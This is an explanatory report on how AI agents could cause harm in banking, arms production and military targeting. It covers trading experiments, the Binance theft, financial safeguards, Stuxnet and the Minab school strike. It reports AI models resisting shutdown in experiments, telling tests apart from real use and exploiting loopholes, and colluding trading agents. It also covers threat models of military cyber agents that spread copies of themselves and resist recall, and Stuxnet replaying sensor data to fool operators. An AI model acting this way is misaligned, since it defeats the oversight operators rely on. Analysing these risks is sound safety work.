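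Not everyone accepts that the fund's program was the main cause. CME, which owns the exchange, objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9 per cent of volume while the program ran. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, some of them on the day of the crash. Whatever the exact mix of causes, the participants used different programs, with no shared model or supplier, and the interaction between those programs caused the damage.

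The Financial Stability Board has observed that several AI agents "may interact in unanticipated ways". Ramasamy quotes this in *Response to Consultation*, a reply to the Board's consultation, and asks for more attention to the points where one agent hands work to another. The same problem could arise within a single bank. If one agent forecasts the cash the bank needs and another raises the money, each may respond to the other's mistakes.

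A downward spiral can end without catastrophe. The flash crash lasted less than half an hour, and no large firm failed because of it. It would have been much more dangerous if prices had stayed low overnight, when lenders and clearing houses work out how much cash their clients owe them.

### Experiments with AI traders

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave in markets. The 2023 insider-trading experiment with GPT-4 tested one agent's honesty. Later studies have focused more on how well agents perform and what happens when they trade with each other.

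In autumn 2025 the start-up Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six leading models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. All six received the same instructions and market data. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and DeepSeek's model about 5 per cent. The other four lost between about 30 and 63 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost the most. A single run this short is very weak evidence of which model trades best. It is more useful as evidence about herding, because the six models traded differently despite having identical instructions and data. Banks that all chose the same model might trade more alike.

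In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve system economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested herding by repeating a classic laboratory experiment with language models in place of people. Each participant gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees how earlier participants traded, and then chooses whether to buy or sell. The price already reflects the earlier trades, so a rational participant should follow the private hint and ignore the crowd. The models followed their hints more often than people had, which suggests that AI traders might make bubbles and panics less likely. But the models could also herd when Hansen and Lee told them to maximise profit in a setting where following others was profitable, and most trading firms would give a similar instruction.

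Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) describes a simulated stock market in which language models played different kinds of investor. The models followed their assigned strategies even when doing so lost them money. Lopez-Lira pointed out that similar instructions could lead models at many firms to make similar trades. Because this risk comes from models following their instructions, making them more obedient would not reduce it.

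*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, describes trading programs that learned by trial and error and could not communicate. The programs still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which earned them higher profits at other investors' expense. This resembles an illegal cartel more than a crash, but it shows that a group of agents can develop behaviour that nobody told them to adopt and that no single firm could detect from its own records.

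All of this work used systems that are at least a year old, which is a long time in AI. The simulated markets also lacked most of the controls of a real exchange. The results are good reasons to test agents in groups before giving them authority, but they are not enough to forecast how often AI agents will cause crashes.

### The Binance theft

In the largest recent loss involving an AI agent or tool, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered, the attackers prepared for months, staged sham job interviews and at some point hijacked an AI tool.

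The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that nothing else about the theft was new, and that the attackers could have carried out every other step without AI. Earlier cases support his argument. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, by tampering with the software its staff used to approve transfers. No AI agent at Bybit played a part. The FBI blamed North Korea for that theft as well.

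The Binance theft was therefore misuse, and it is not evidence that an AI system might rob a bank on its own initiative. It does show that attackers can use a firm's own AI tool as one step in an attack. At $6.3 billion, the theft scores 66 on Apollo's scale, so an attack involving an AI tool has now passed the threshold of a national emergency. It is unclear how much of the loss Binance could have avoided by limiting the tool, because the attackers had spent months finding ways in and might have found another.

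### The regulators' warnings

Two months before the theft, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned of attacks of this general kind in a letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 countries. The board published the letter on 31 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026) gives its date as 28 August.

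In *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, Martin (2026) reports that Bailey called the cyber risk from the most advanced AI models the "most immediate concern". The Financial Stability Board (2026) explains in its summary that such models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks, which could undermine confidence across the whole market. Bailey asked firms to prepare for several institutions failing at once, or for a shared supplier failing, and to make sure that they could rebuild their systems from "bare metal" (empty machines).

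The letter provides limited evidence about runaway agents, because most of the AI risk it describes concerns attackers who use AI, and much of the rest is about ordinary financial weakness. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises Bailey's worries about rising leverage in share markets and about investments that link AI companies to the large cloud providers. Bailey warned that one large shock could set off several of these weaknesses together. A wave of automated selling by AI agents could also do far more harm in a market where many funds have leverage of 10 than in a calm market, which would absorb it.

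Martin compares the letter with a scenario in Britain's *National Risk Register*, in which attackers overwrite the data on a financial institution's hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw money. An AI agent with permission to correct ledgers could in principle cause the same loss of trust without an attacker. It might do this gradually, making small false corrections until nobody knew which backup was accurate.

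The board's June draft suggested that firms might treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their staff procedures to them. The board dropped this idea from its final guidance of 15 October, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It instead stresses that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, and it asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The change was sensible, because a bank can trust an employee partly because the employee fears dismissal or prison, and it has no equivalent way to deter an agent. However, the guidance is voluntary.

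The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper that does not set out the regulator's policy, gives the most detailed treatment of delegated power. It judges a firm's defences by their speed, the reach of a disruption, the authority of the AI system and how far people can trust a recovery. The test for authority is whether a firm controls the outcome it intended as well as the actions it permitted. The imaginary bank fails this test because nobody intended its agent to empty the account, yet the agent had permission for every payment below the limit.

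The paper also points out that a bank may believe it has spread its risk by using several suppliers when all of them rely on the same AI model, cloud service or login system. Only a regulator that can see many banks' contracts is likely to notice this.

### Finance's own safeguards

After the flash crash and Knight's collapse, regulators and exchanges in the United States and Europe tightened their controls on automated trading. The table lists the main controls.

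| Safeguard | What it does | Rule that requires it | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Blocks an order that is too large, too far from the market price or beyond the firm's means | The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010; EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Harm made up of many acceptable orders; limits that staff can override |
| Trading halt | Pauses one share or a whole market | US exchange rules that the SEC approved; the EU's MiFID II directive | Markets with no common halt, such as cryptocurrency |
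| Kill switch | Cancels all of a firm's unfilled orders at once | EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Trades the firm has already made |
| Reversal of trades | Lets an exchange cancel clearly mistaken trades | The exchanges' own rules | Trades at plausible prices; most payments |

Pre-trade limits are the strongest of these against a runaway agent, because they block orders before they do harm and do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. The Market Access Rule requires brokers to keep these limits under their direct and exclusive control. That should prevent a customer's trading agent from changing them, though a broker would also have to prevent its own agents from doing so. The rule already applied when Knight failed, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to the router, the loss might have been trivial.

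A trading limit stops only the orders it covers. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. British regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the remaining $189 billion went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a long list of warnings without reading all of them. An AI agent would presumably read the whole list, but if it had the authority to dismiss warnings, the bank would be relying on the agent's judgement.

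Trading halts have changed a good deal since 2010. In the US, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, and again if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Separate price bands can pause trading in individual shares for five minutes. The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, during the first panic over Covid-19, and trading resumed in an orderly way. They are well suited to cases where many agents sell at once, because they give people time to check whether the reason for selling is real.

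Trading halts can also make it harder to price assets. On 24 August 2015, price bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, and investors struggled to value some funds because shares inside them were not trading. Bryan Zhang, who wrote a foreword to the Dubai paper, warns more generally that defensive actions which protect one institution can amplify a disruption when many institutions take them together. For example, in the 2010 flash crash, each firm that paused its own program was being prudent, but together the pauses removed the buyers.

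Kill switches have a similar weakness. The EU rules require a firm to be able to cancel all of its unfilled orders immediately and to have monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. These measures are close to ideal for stopping an agent that sends bad orders, but the firm still owns whatever the agent has already bought. By mid-morning, Knight's biggest problem was its unwanted shares, which a kill switch could not have removed.

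Firms may also rely on safeguards with the same faults. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* criticises the Financial Stability Board for worrying about firms that trade with the same models while overlooking firms that check their models in the same way. An advisory firm has an interest in finding such gaps, but the point is sound. If 50 banks used one company's tool to monitor their AI agents, a behaviour that the tool missed at one bank would probably go unnoticed at the other 49.

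Exchanges can cancel trades, but they do it sparingly. After the flash crash, they cancelled only trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from the shares' price just before it, so an investor who sold at half price could not get the trade cancelled. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. This restraint makes sense because the other party to a trade may already have used the money, and traders could not rely on a market in which any losing firm could undo its trades.

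Payments are even harder to reverse. A transfer over Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's network for large payments, is final once the money reaches the receiving bank's account. EU rules require an instant payment in euros to arrive within ten seconds, at any hour. A bank that detects a bad payment after it arrives can only ask for the money back. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually harder to recover, since there may be no receiving bank to ask.

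Human approval does not always prevent mistaken payments. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the transfer. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Citibank won the right to recover it only after two years in court. A bank whose AI agent rapidly made errors like this one could run out of cash long before a court ruled on recovering the money.

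Banks could reduce the danger by holding unusual payments for an hour, particularly those to new recipients. This would catch many thefts, but it would not have caught the Revlon payment, which went to the right lenders. It would also delay some legitimate payments, which can leave other banks short of money. A cap on the total that an agent can send in an hour, such as the one the imaginary bank's analysts proposed, avoids part of this problem. But the cap has to be high enough for the bank's busiest hour, and an agent could do its damage then.

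## AI systems in weapons production and defence

Most military uses of AI still have physical steps between the software and the damage. A faulty fuse, for example, does no harm until somebody fits it to a missile and fires it, whereas a bad payment can become final within seconds. The table lists these steps for four kinds of work.

| What the AI system does | What could go wrong without the operator's consent | What still stands between the system and harm |
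|---|---|---|
| Designs weapons | It proposes a dangerous design that nobody asked for, or a flawed part that engineers accept | Somebody has to obtain the materials, then make, test and deliver the weapon |
| Runs arms factories | It changes machine settings and records faulty weapons as sound | Inspections, test firings, time in storage and a decision to use the weapon |
| Selects targets | It recommends a civilian site, or more targets than people can check | A person's approval, and a crew or launcher with a loaded weapon |
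| Acts as a cyber weapon | It attacks the wrong networks, or carries on after a recall order | Disconnected networks, manual controls and mechanical safety devices at the target |

A cyber weapon faces the fewest physical obstacles, because it does its damage through networks and may not need human help at all.

### Weapons laboratories

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022), the best-known example of AI in weapon design, reported that software built to find medicines had proposed about 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. The researchers made none of them, and predictions of toxicity can be wrong. Turning even a proven poison into an effective weapon is difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and an already well-known nerve agent, but its 1995 attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed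 just over a dozen people.

The study was a warning about misuse, because the researchers chose the software's goal. In a loss of control, an AI system would have to pursue such a design without being asked, then get people or automated equipment to make it. Fewer steps require a person in a laboratory where software can start a synthesis by itself, so the operator should grant that permission separately from any others.

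Government weapons laboratories also use general AI models, but little is publicly known about what they use them for. In January 2025 OpenAI announced plans to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. According to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the agency that maintains American warheads told its teams in March 2026 to pause work that used Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The agency had therefore been paying for such work, which could have been anything from summarising documents to writing simulation code.

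Using AI systems for simulation code would be more worrying. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons laboratories came to rely on simulations and smaller experiments. A subtle mistake by an AI system in a simulation could therefore go unnoticed for longer than a mistake in a rifle's design, because the rifle would soon be fired.

### Arms factories

Arms makers are adopting AI quickly, judging by their announcements. In January 2025 the American company Anduril announced a factory in Ohio that would use Anduril's own production software to build tens of thousands of drones and other weapons a year. In December 2025 the US Navy announced $448 million for shipbuilding software based on products from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The Navy said a trial at a submarine builder had cut one planning job from 160 hours to under ten minutes.

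These announcements come from buyers and sellers who want to show progress, and they mostly describe planning and scheduling. They do not show whether any AI agent can change machine settings on a munitions line without approval. There is very little public evidence on that point, and arms makers have good reasons not to release more.

There is pressure to automate. The United States hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Using weapons at that rate gives factories a strong reason to remove steps that slow production, including inspections.

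### Stuxnet

The closest precedent for the imaginary fuse factory is Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant had no internet connection, so the program probably arrived on a removable drive. It then took over the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges and repeatedly changed their speed, which wore them out or broke them.

Ralph Langner, a German control-systems engineer who analysed Stuxnet's code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them while it raised the pressure inside the centrifuges, so the operators' screens continued to show normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. A security company in Belarus exposed Stuxnet in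 June 2010 after looking into computers in Iran that kept restarting.

The staff at Natanz could have shut the plant down at any time, but they had no reason to. They gradually lost control because they were acting on false information.

The makers of Stuxnet, an attack that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, needed detailed knowledge of the plant they targeted. An AI agent that runs a production line would already have such knowledge of its own plant and a connection to the machines.

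The Stuxnet case also weakens the argument that an arms plant is safe if it keeps its AI agents off the internet. Isolation stops an agent from reaching outsiders, but it doesn't protect the machines inside the plant. Stuxnet eventually infected around 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, so its makers had lost control of where it spread. It did little harm outside Natanz because they had written it to attack only equipment arranged like the equipment there.

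### Finding a hidden fault

Weapons makers have a defence that banks lack, because they can test samples before anyone depends on the product. Suppose that a fraction p of the fuses in a batch are faulty and inspectors fire n of them, chosen at random. The chance that they miss the fault is:

(1 − p)^n

If 2 per cent of the fuses in a batch are faulty and the inspectors fire 50, they have a 36 per cent chance of missing the fault. If ten batches have the same fault, the chance of missing it in all ten is about one in 24,000. The inspectors are therefore very likely to find a persistent fault, but this calculation holds only if they choose the samples and record the results themselves, leaving neither job to the agent.

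Tests also miss faults that appear only after years in storage or in conditions that nobody tried. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that ran too deep and often failed to explode. These faults involved neither sabotage nor software. The Navy had done very little live testing because torpedoes were expensive. Officials blamed the submarine crews, and the main faults took almost two years to correct. The delay between making a weapon and using it gives people time to find a fault, but it also allows the same fault to be built into a whole stockpile before anyone notices.

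### Cyber weapons that plan for themselves

Stuxnet followed instructions that people had written in advance. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider weapons that would plan and carry out whole operations on their own. They think AI safety researchers have been too vague about how a loss of control would cause damage, while specialists in military ethics have concentrated on armed robots. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

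1. AI tools can already do nearly every stage of a cyberattack, so an autonomous cyber weapon is mainly a problem of combining them.
2. States have strong reasons to build such weapons, to aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies, and to field them before they are ready.
3. A cyber agent could spread copies or parts of itself across many networks, so that no single disconnection would stop it.
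4. If control were lost, the agent could go on attacking services that people need to survive, and nobody could be certain of having removed it.
5. Military cyber agents are therefore a credible path to catastrophe, even without superintelligent AI.

They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, near the bottom of their range for catastrophes.

Later events have supported the claim about capability. Dubber and Lazar examined a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack and found AI tools for every stage except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access it has gained. They admitted that a reliable planner was still only a possibility. The break-in at Hugging Face a year later involved the sort of planning that had been missing, though it was far from an attack on a power grid.

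The case for state interest is plausible but less certain. Many states already use cyber weapons to threaten infrastructure. Dubber and Lazar add that a small country might want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills the country's leaders or cuts the country off. This is the most alarming part of the paper because such a weapon would have to keep working without contact from headquarters, so its makers would deliberately make it hard to recall. But a weapon that a state cannot recall might attack the state's own power stations, which is a strong reason for caution. In 2025 there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

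The argument is weakest on survival, because it is hard to copy and run a large model unnoticed. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model split between distant machines would also suffer from delays and limited bandwidth, but they treat these as engineering problems that might take a few more years to solve. They answer the objection that defenders would notice the transfer of such a large model by pointing out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected promptly. But those thieves only had to move files, whereas a model would also have to keep running for months. Dubber and Lazar suggest that it might use idle machines and leave only tiny programs elsewhere, but defenders could then look for the few large hosts.

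Computer networks use strict formats, so an AI agent has less to misinterpret there than a drone does on a battlefield. Simple worms have also done billions of dollars of damage with no ability to adapt. These points are a good reply to the objection that AI agents are too fragile to do harm unsupervised. They are less convincing on whether a fragile agent could survive for years while defenders studied it.

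Finally, they doubt that a treaty would work. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state cannot show inspectors the weaknesses it exploits without making those weaknesses useless. They may well be right about verification. They also claim that a ban would make defenders complacent, but this is speculation, and the same objection would apply to almost any arms treaty.

The paper gives a better explanation of why an agent would be hard to remove than of why anyone would lose control of it. It mentions a deployment that goes wrong and an escape from a development laboratory, but gives little detail on either. An ordinary error, such as a wrong list of targets followed by a broken communications link, might be enough to cause a loss of control.

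The damage would depend on whether people could still run essential services by hand. When attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the switches manually. Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping this ability, and warn that much existing infrastructure lacks it, largely because of cost.

### The Minab school strike

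Dubber and Lazar worry less about armed robots, because a drone needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They compare losing control of a single drone to an industrial accident. But this limit does not apply to a targeting system, because if people accept its recommendations, an air force supplies the fuel and ammunition.

The main American system of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and can suggest targets and the weapons to use on them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. Claude summarised documents for it. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), the Trump administration has said in a court filing that Elon Musk's Grok also helped enable strikes on Iran.

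On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. The school was on the same block as Revolutionary Guards' navy buildings, which Just Security, a law journal, describes as a lawful target.

The first explanation for the strike was outdated intelligence. A preliminary inquiry found that US Central Command had used coordinates based on old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. In March officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources said that AI might have prevented the strike. The compound was probably on a target list that people had built up over decades.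 Newer satellite images showed extra walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search could have found the school.

By July, three sources had told CNN that the US military's targeting software contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified the site as a school.

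The case that AI contributed to the Minab strike became stronger in September. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg about a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI (Torpey, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Outlook India reported the same month that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

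These accounts may be compatible. If Maven took the site from an old list, it could have worked as designed and still recommended a school. Palantir's denial might then be true in a narrow sense, and the officials might also be right that people trusted the recommendation too much. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. Lawmakers cited by the American broadcaster KEYT say that Central Command has held the report since an initial version was submitted in April. O'Connor found that it was still unreleased in late November.

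### Whether approval amounted to control

David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision to launch the strike that hit the school. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. If they are right about the human decision, human approval did not keep the school from being hit.

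Lack of time is one possible reason. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. But 42 reviewers working at the same time, around the clock, could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets. Staff had also selected many of the fixed targets long before the war. If reviewers had to hurry, it was largely because of the pace commanders had chosen.

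More time would not have helped a reviewer who saw only the old data. In the safety engineers' terms, the person approving the strike and the software recommending it may have relied on the same false picture of the target. A second opinion based on the same database adds very little. Approval works as a control only if reviewers have information from another source and are free to refuse without having to justify the delay.

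Some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the strike that the United States had hit the school, according to Torpey. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after such harm. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards.

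Fatal targeting errors also happen without AI. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. But the claim that AI makes targeting more careful lacks support. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of the Pentagon's Maven AI system in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Those figures are old, and newer versions may be much more accurate.

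Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). That could lead to useful features, such as an automatic check of each target against public maps. Since Maven's users reportedly bypassed existing alerts, the military would also need to block a strike until somebody had dealt with the alert.

The Minab case does not meet most definitions of loss of control, because nobody is known to have tried to stop a system and failed. It is better evidence of error, and of how little human approval may do to prevent it.

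### US rules on autonomous weapons

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. The main rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

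The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are among the exceptions, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic testing. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the commander's limits on time and place should break it off or request operator input before continuing.

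These rules are sensible for a drone that chooses its own targets, but they leave two large gaps. Maven falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person selects the target from its suggestions, so even a hurried approval keeps a strike outside the special reviews. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, so it would not apply to the agents Dubber and Lazar worry about.

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, the US Congress said in a defence law that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use them. Neither commitment stops AI from influencing the warnings and assessments a president receives.

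In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services. Suppliers could then no longer use their contracts to forbid uses that the law allows. The directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

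Anthropic refused the new terms. It had already dropped most of its restrictions on military use, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use emergency powers to force it to supply the model. When Anthropic did not agree, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still in use.

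This dispute is mainly about who controls a model after delivery. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case against Anthropic, argued that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which led officials to wonder whether the company might withdraw its support. As the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues, a supplier that can alter or withhold a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it means no harm. Officials accountable to voters, rather than company executives, should decide how to fight a war.

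Anthropic answered that it had no such power, and the California court found this undisputed. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and it cannot read the military's prompts. A deployed model stays the same until it is replaced by a new one, which Anthropic has to train and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing even the two bans.

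On 27 August 2026 the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. It also noted that officials now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials had also continued to negotiate with Anthropic after calling it a threat.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a parallel case under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law does not require a bad motive. On the point about access, it reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of the model through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented,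 arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

The majority has a point about updates, but its reasoning could apply to every AI company. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of Claude's competitors. Choosing a supplier that accepts every lawful use solves the problem of refusal, but its model may still have a fault or a goal that nobody intended, and the Pentagon would have just as much trouble finding it.

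On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). The case was still open in November, so the designation under the broader law remained in force.

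The facts established in California matter for safety whoever wins, because if a deployed model began to act against orders, the armed forces would have to notice and stop it without the developer's direct help.

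## The assumptions behind the scenarios

The scenarios for banks, arms plants and armed forces rest on much the same argument, although few of the people who publish them write it out. It has six premises:

1. Operators give AI systems broad authority in critical places.
2. A system departs from what its operators intend.
3. Its access is enough to do very large harm.
4. The harm outpaces detection and response.
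5. Attempts to stop the system fail.
6. The harm spreads beyond the organisation.

If all six assumptions hold for one system at the same time, the result is a catastrophic loss of control. No known incident meets all six. Knight Capital's trading software had wide authority, acted faster than the staff could respond and kept trading after their first attempted fix, but no other large firm failed along with Knight. OpenAI's test agents got around the first attempt to contain them, but nobody had given them authority over anything critical.

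### Authority, and departures from it

Evidence for the first premise is growing. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) found that critical infrastructure in the United States increasingly relies on AI for core operations. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course.

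The examples play down the danger in finance. In them, an AI failure at a bank might cause an unneeded fraud alert, whereas one at a water utility could cut off the water supply. That may be true of a system that only flags payments, but a system that sends them could do far more harm. Relying on an AI system is also different from letting it act on its own. A utility can depend heavily on an AI forecast but still need a person to act on it.

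In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where mistakes would do serious harm. They therefore doubt that operators will hand over authority quickly. They may well be right about the average bank, but a catastrophe could start at the least cautious one. Some AI systems also come into use without any decision by management. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for cases where staff troubleshoot equipment or write code with unapproved tools, and nobody reviews the tools or logs what they do.

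Hardly anyone disputes the second premise after the test incidents of summer 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model can therefore pass with a dangerous ability that nobody has detected, so operators may not see a departure coming.

However, most departures are too small or brief to matter. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets one in a million badly wrong. It will make a bad mistake about every 100 days, but the mistake will usually be something like a duplicate payment or a wrongly rejected part. The argument requires a departure that either continues or does great harm at once. Such departures must be much rarer, and nobody has measured how rare. But the cause can be an attacker, a software fault or a misaligned goal, so a critic has to show that serious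 departures are unlikely whatever their cause.

### Access and speed

An agent's operator mostly decides whether it has enough access to do very large harm. A bank that limits each payment to $1 million, but not the number of payments, has given its agent that much access and made the third premise true. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen access over time, even where operators start cautiously. They also think advanced systems may one day persuade poorly informed users to grant extra permissions.

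Small permissions can add up across agents, even if, as a sceptic might argue, no well-run bank would give one agent so much power. For example, one agent might be allowed to add suppliers to a list, and another to pay any supplier on the list. Neither permission looks alarming, but together they allow payments to anybody. The Binance theft shows that an attack that uses an AI tool as one step can reach very large sums.

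The fourth premise is that harm can happen faster than people can respond. This has already occurred with computer worms and trading software, and operators of critical infrastructure have particular reasons to be slow. Thapa and colleagues point out that these operators run their systems continuously, so they have few opportunities to test or repair them. They also depend on models that a supplier controls, often alongside old equipment, and many lack staff and procedures for an AI incident.

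One objection to the premise that people will not catch a fault in time is that defenders can use automation too. A program that freezes a payment agent within a second would stop almost any runaway agent in time. The objection is strong where the harm is easy to recognise, such as an order far above a limit, but weaker where each action looks ordinary and only the pattern is wrong. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also miss the same faults, and one that freezes payments too readily will cause stoppages of its own. The premise is most plausible for harm that takes seconds or stays hidden for months. Between those extremes, people have a good chance of catching the fault.

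### Experiments on shutdown

Researchers have tested the fifth premise in the laboratory, mostly by checking whether models interfere with their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), reviews this work. In one study it covers, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

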